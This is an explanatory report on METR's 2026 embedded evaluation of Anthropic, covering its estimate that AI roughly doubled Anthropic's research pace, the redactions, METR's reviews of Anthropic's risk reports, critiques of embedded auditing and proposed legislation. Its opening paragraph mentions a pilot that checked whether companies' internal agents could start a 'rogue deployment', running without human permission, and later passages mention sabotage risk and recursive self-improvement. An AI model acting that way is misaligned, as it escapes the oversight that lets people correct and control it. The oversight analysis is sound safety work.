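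OpenAI too promised to accept outside assessment when it signed the accord. It had already worked with METR, which published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had also taken part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed whole companies instead of single models, and examined whether the AI agents they used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

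### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November addressed the first of Amodei's two worries, whether AI is speeding up AI development and by how much. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team looked at internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR says it also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

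The main measurement uses an index, AECI, that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

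AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding may not apply to messier real-world work.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI, such as more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, one reading of this guess is that AI added 0.8 and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2), which is less than the doubling over time.

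Outsiders could not have done this analysis well. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models, so it relied partly on scores that Anthropic gave it. Its access fell well short of Brundage and colleagues' third level of assurance.

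### What the redactions removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

The redaction serves two purposes, which makes the reason for it hard to judge. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it would help rivals speed up, which Amodei wants to prevent. Anthropic would also lose its lead. Readers can't tell which purpose mattered more, and Anthropic may not have had to choose between them.

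METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions rest on published evidence. In an ordinary redacted document, readers may not be able to tell whether a black bar hides a customer's name or a fact essential to the conclusions. METR says that the table, or a description elsewhere in the report, covers every redaction that was important for its conclusions, although it found some of them hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

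For example, a reader can follow the estimate of 1.9, argue with the choice of dates, and see how the estimate changes when other companies' models are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of computing power, for instance, could slow research however good the AI is. This finding may be the most important conclusion in the report, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A reader who thinks computing power will soon run short can't check whether METR considered this properly.

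The table can't show how someone else would have interpreted the missing evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Competent readers would mostly agree about a plain measurement, but other experts might well have drawn a different conclusion from this evidence, and they can't see it.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's own reports

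METR has reviewed several of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of its models. For its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy. These reviews are a useful test of independence because METR had to judge the company's arguments while depending on it for access.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up research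 before it could do all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. If METR had given only its verdict, readers would not have learned how weak the report's argument was.

The report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and the survey itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Any system for checking redactions has this gap, since a company can avoid redacting information by leaving it out of the document.

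The next disagreement was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires the company to recognise when AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible reason for it.

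In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains, as Benzinga (2026) reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

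In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. The company had already changed its own position by then, saying in its US filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Progress is estimated at 1.9 times the old rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the evidence does not settle whether the rate has doubled. But an early warning should probably go off when the danger is plausible, before it is proven.

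### Objections to evaluators on the inside

Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people more than to documents, but doubts that embedding auditors in companies is the way to provide it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk will go to the Friday drinks, enjoy them, and find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

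Bank supervision gives some support to the worry that evaluators working inside a company will come to defer to it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its failings. His 2009 report found that the bank's examiners deferred too much to the banks they supervised, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks. METR's record so far is the best reply to this worry. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded in a published review that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it had not declared. That is encouraging, but capture can also happen slowly. Replacing the team every year or two would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

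*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects to METR's small staff, its social ties to Anthropic and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access. Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and people without any may not know enough to do the work. Evaluators can at least disclose their ties. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

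The size of the staff is a more practical problem. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's work, and most of it went to one question. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, and that it can't audit a role it lacks. METR evidently learned a lot without meeting this very demanding standard. But Amodei also wants evaluators to follow training, watch for incidents and verify safety commitments, and six people can't do all of that at a frontier company. They will have to choose what to check, and the company's staff will know what is left unchecked.

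Anthropic would look bad if it ended METR's access after a critical report, which gives METR some protection. But a company could retaliate less visibly, by answering requests more slowly or giving the next interesting question to another evaluator. METR would find it hard to prove that either was a punishment.

Chiodo also objects to the redaction right, saying that a company that reserves it in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, because some information, such as the way around a safeguard, is dangerous to publish, and nobody would let evaluators see it without some protection. Edwards argues more persuasively that redaction will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's right to criticise a redaction partly addresses this, because METR can tell the public that it disagrees. However, only someone who can see the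 removed text can decide who is right.

METR has fewer financial conflicts of interest than most auditors because it relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR mostly used for data analysis, and other AI companies have also given it access and free use. This is worth far less to METR than Enron's fees were to Andersen, but an evaluator that loses access to the leading companies may find it harder to attract donations. Donations are also an uncertain way to fund supervision that must continue as long as companies build frontier models.

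Companies reasonably worry that evaluators who know their secrets become targets for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving evaluators company laptops lowers this risk but lets the company see much of what they do.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on conversations with employees need those employees to feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

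The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

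Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared or what the policies allowed, so they can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but it could use the same rule to discourage frank conversations with evaluators. Whatever happened, employees elsewhere who read about the case may send an evaluator's next question to the legal department, which would undo much of the benefit of embedding evaluators. Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's staff like colleagues helps, but employees would be safer with a written rule about what they may say and a promise not to punish them for saying it.

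### If access were a legal duty

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary promises to a proposal for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Their models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
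5. Developers must pace the frontier more generally.

Amodei says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so a law that also bound Anthropic's competitors would serve both its commercial interest and the public interest.

A legal duty would change METR's position most when it disagreed with a company, because the company could not end METR's access or let it diminish without breaking the law. Evaluators have so far had to take many of a developer's answers on trust. A law could make it an offence to mislead evaluators, and could protect employees who speak to them. It could also stop evaluators from going straight to a job at the company, as American law does for senior bank examiners, who must wait a year.

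Someone other than the company would need to decide on redactions. A law could let the company propose them and a public authority approve or reject them after reading the full text. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's complete report now, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then at least ask why nobody found a bottleneck. But legislators who require an audit do not always give officials a clear right to the unredacted report, as the Illinois law shows.

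Requiring companies to admit evaluators also has drawbacks. Anthropic invited METR in, so Anthropic's staff had little reason to treat the evaluators as opponents. If an evaluator's notes could lead to a fine, employees would probably want a lawyer present and would write less down. Bank examiners work under these conditions and still learn a lot, though they have the support of a whole agency.

The speed limits would be the hardest part to enforce. Suppose a law forbade a developer to improve its models at more than twice the historical rate. METR's main estimate puts Anthropic at 1.9 times that rate, just within the limit. Counting other developers' models would lower the estimate to 1.4, while another reasonable choice of method would raise it to 2.9, well over the limit. Legislators would have to choose the method before setting the limit, and the developer would still produce most of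 the data.
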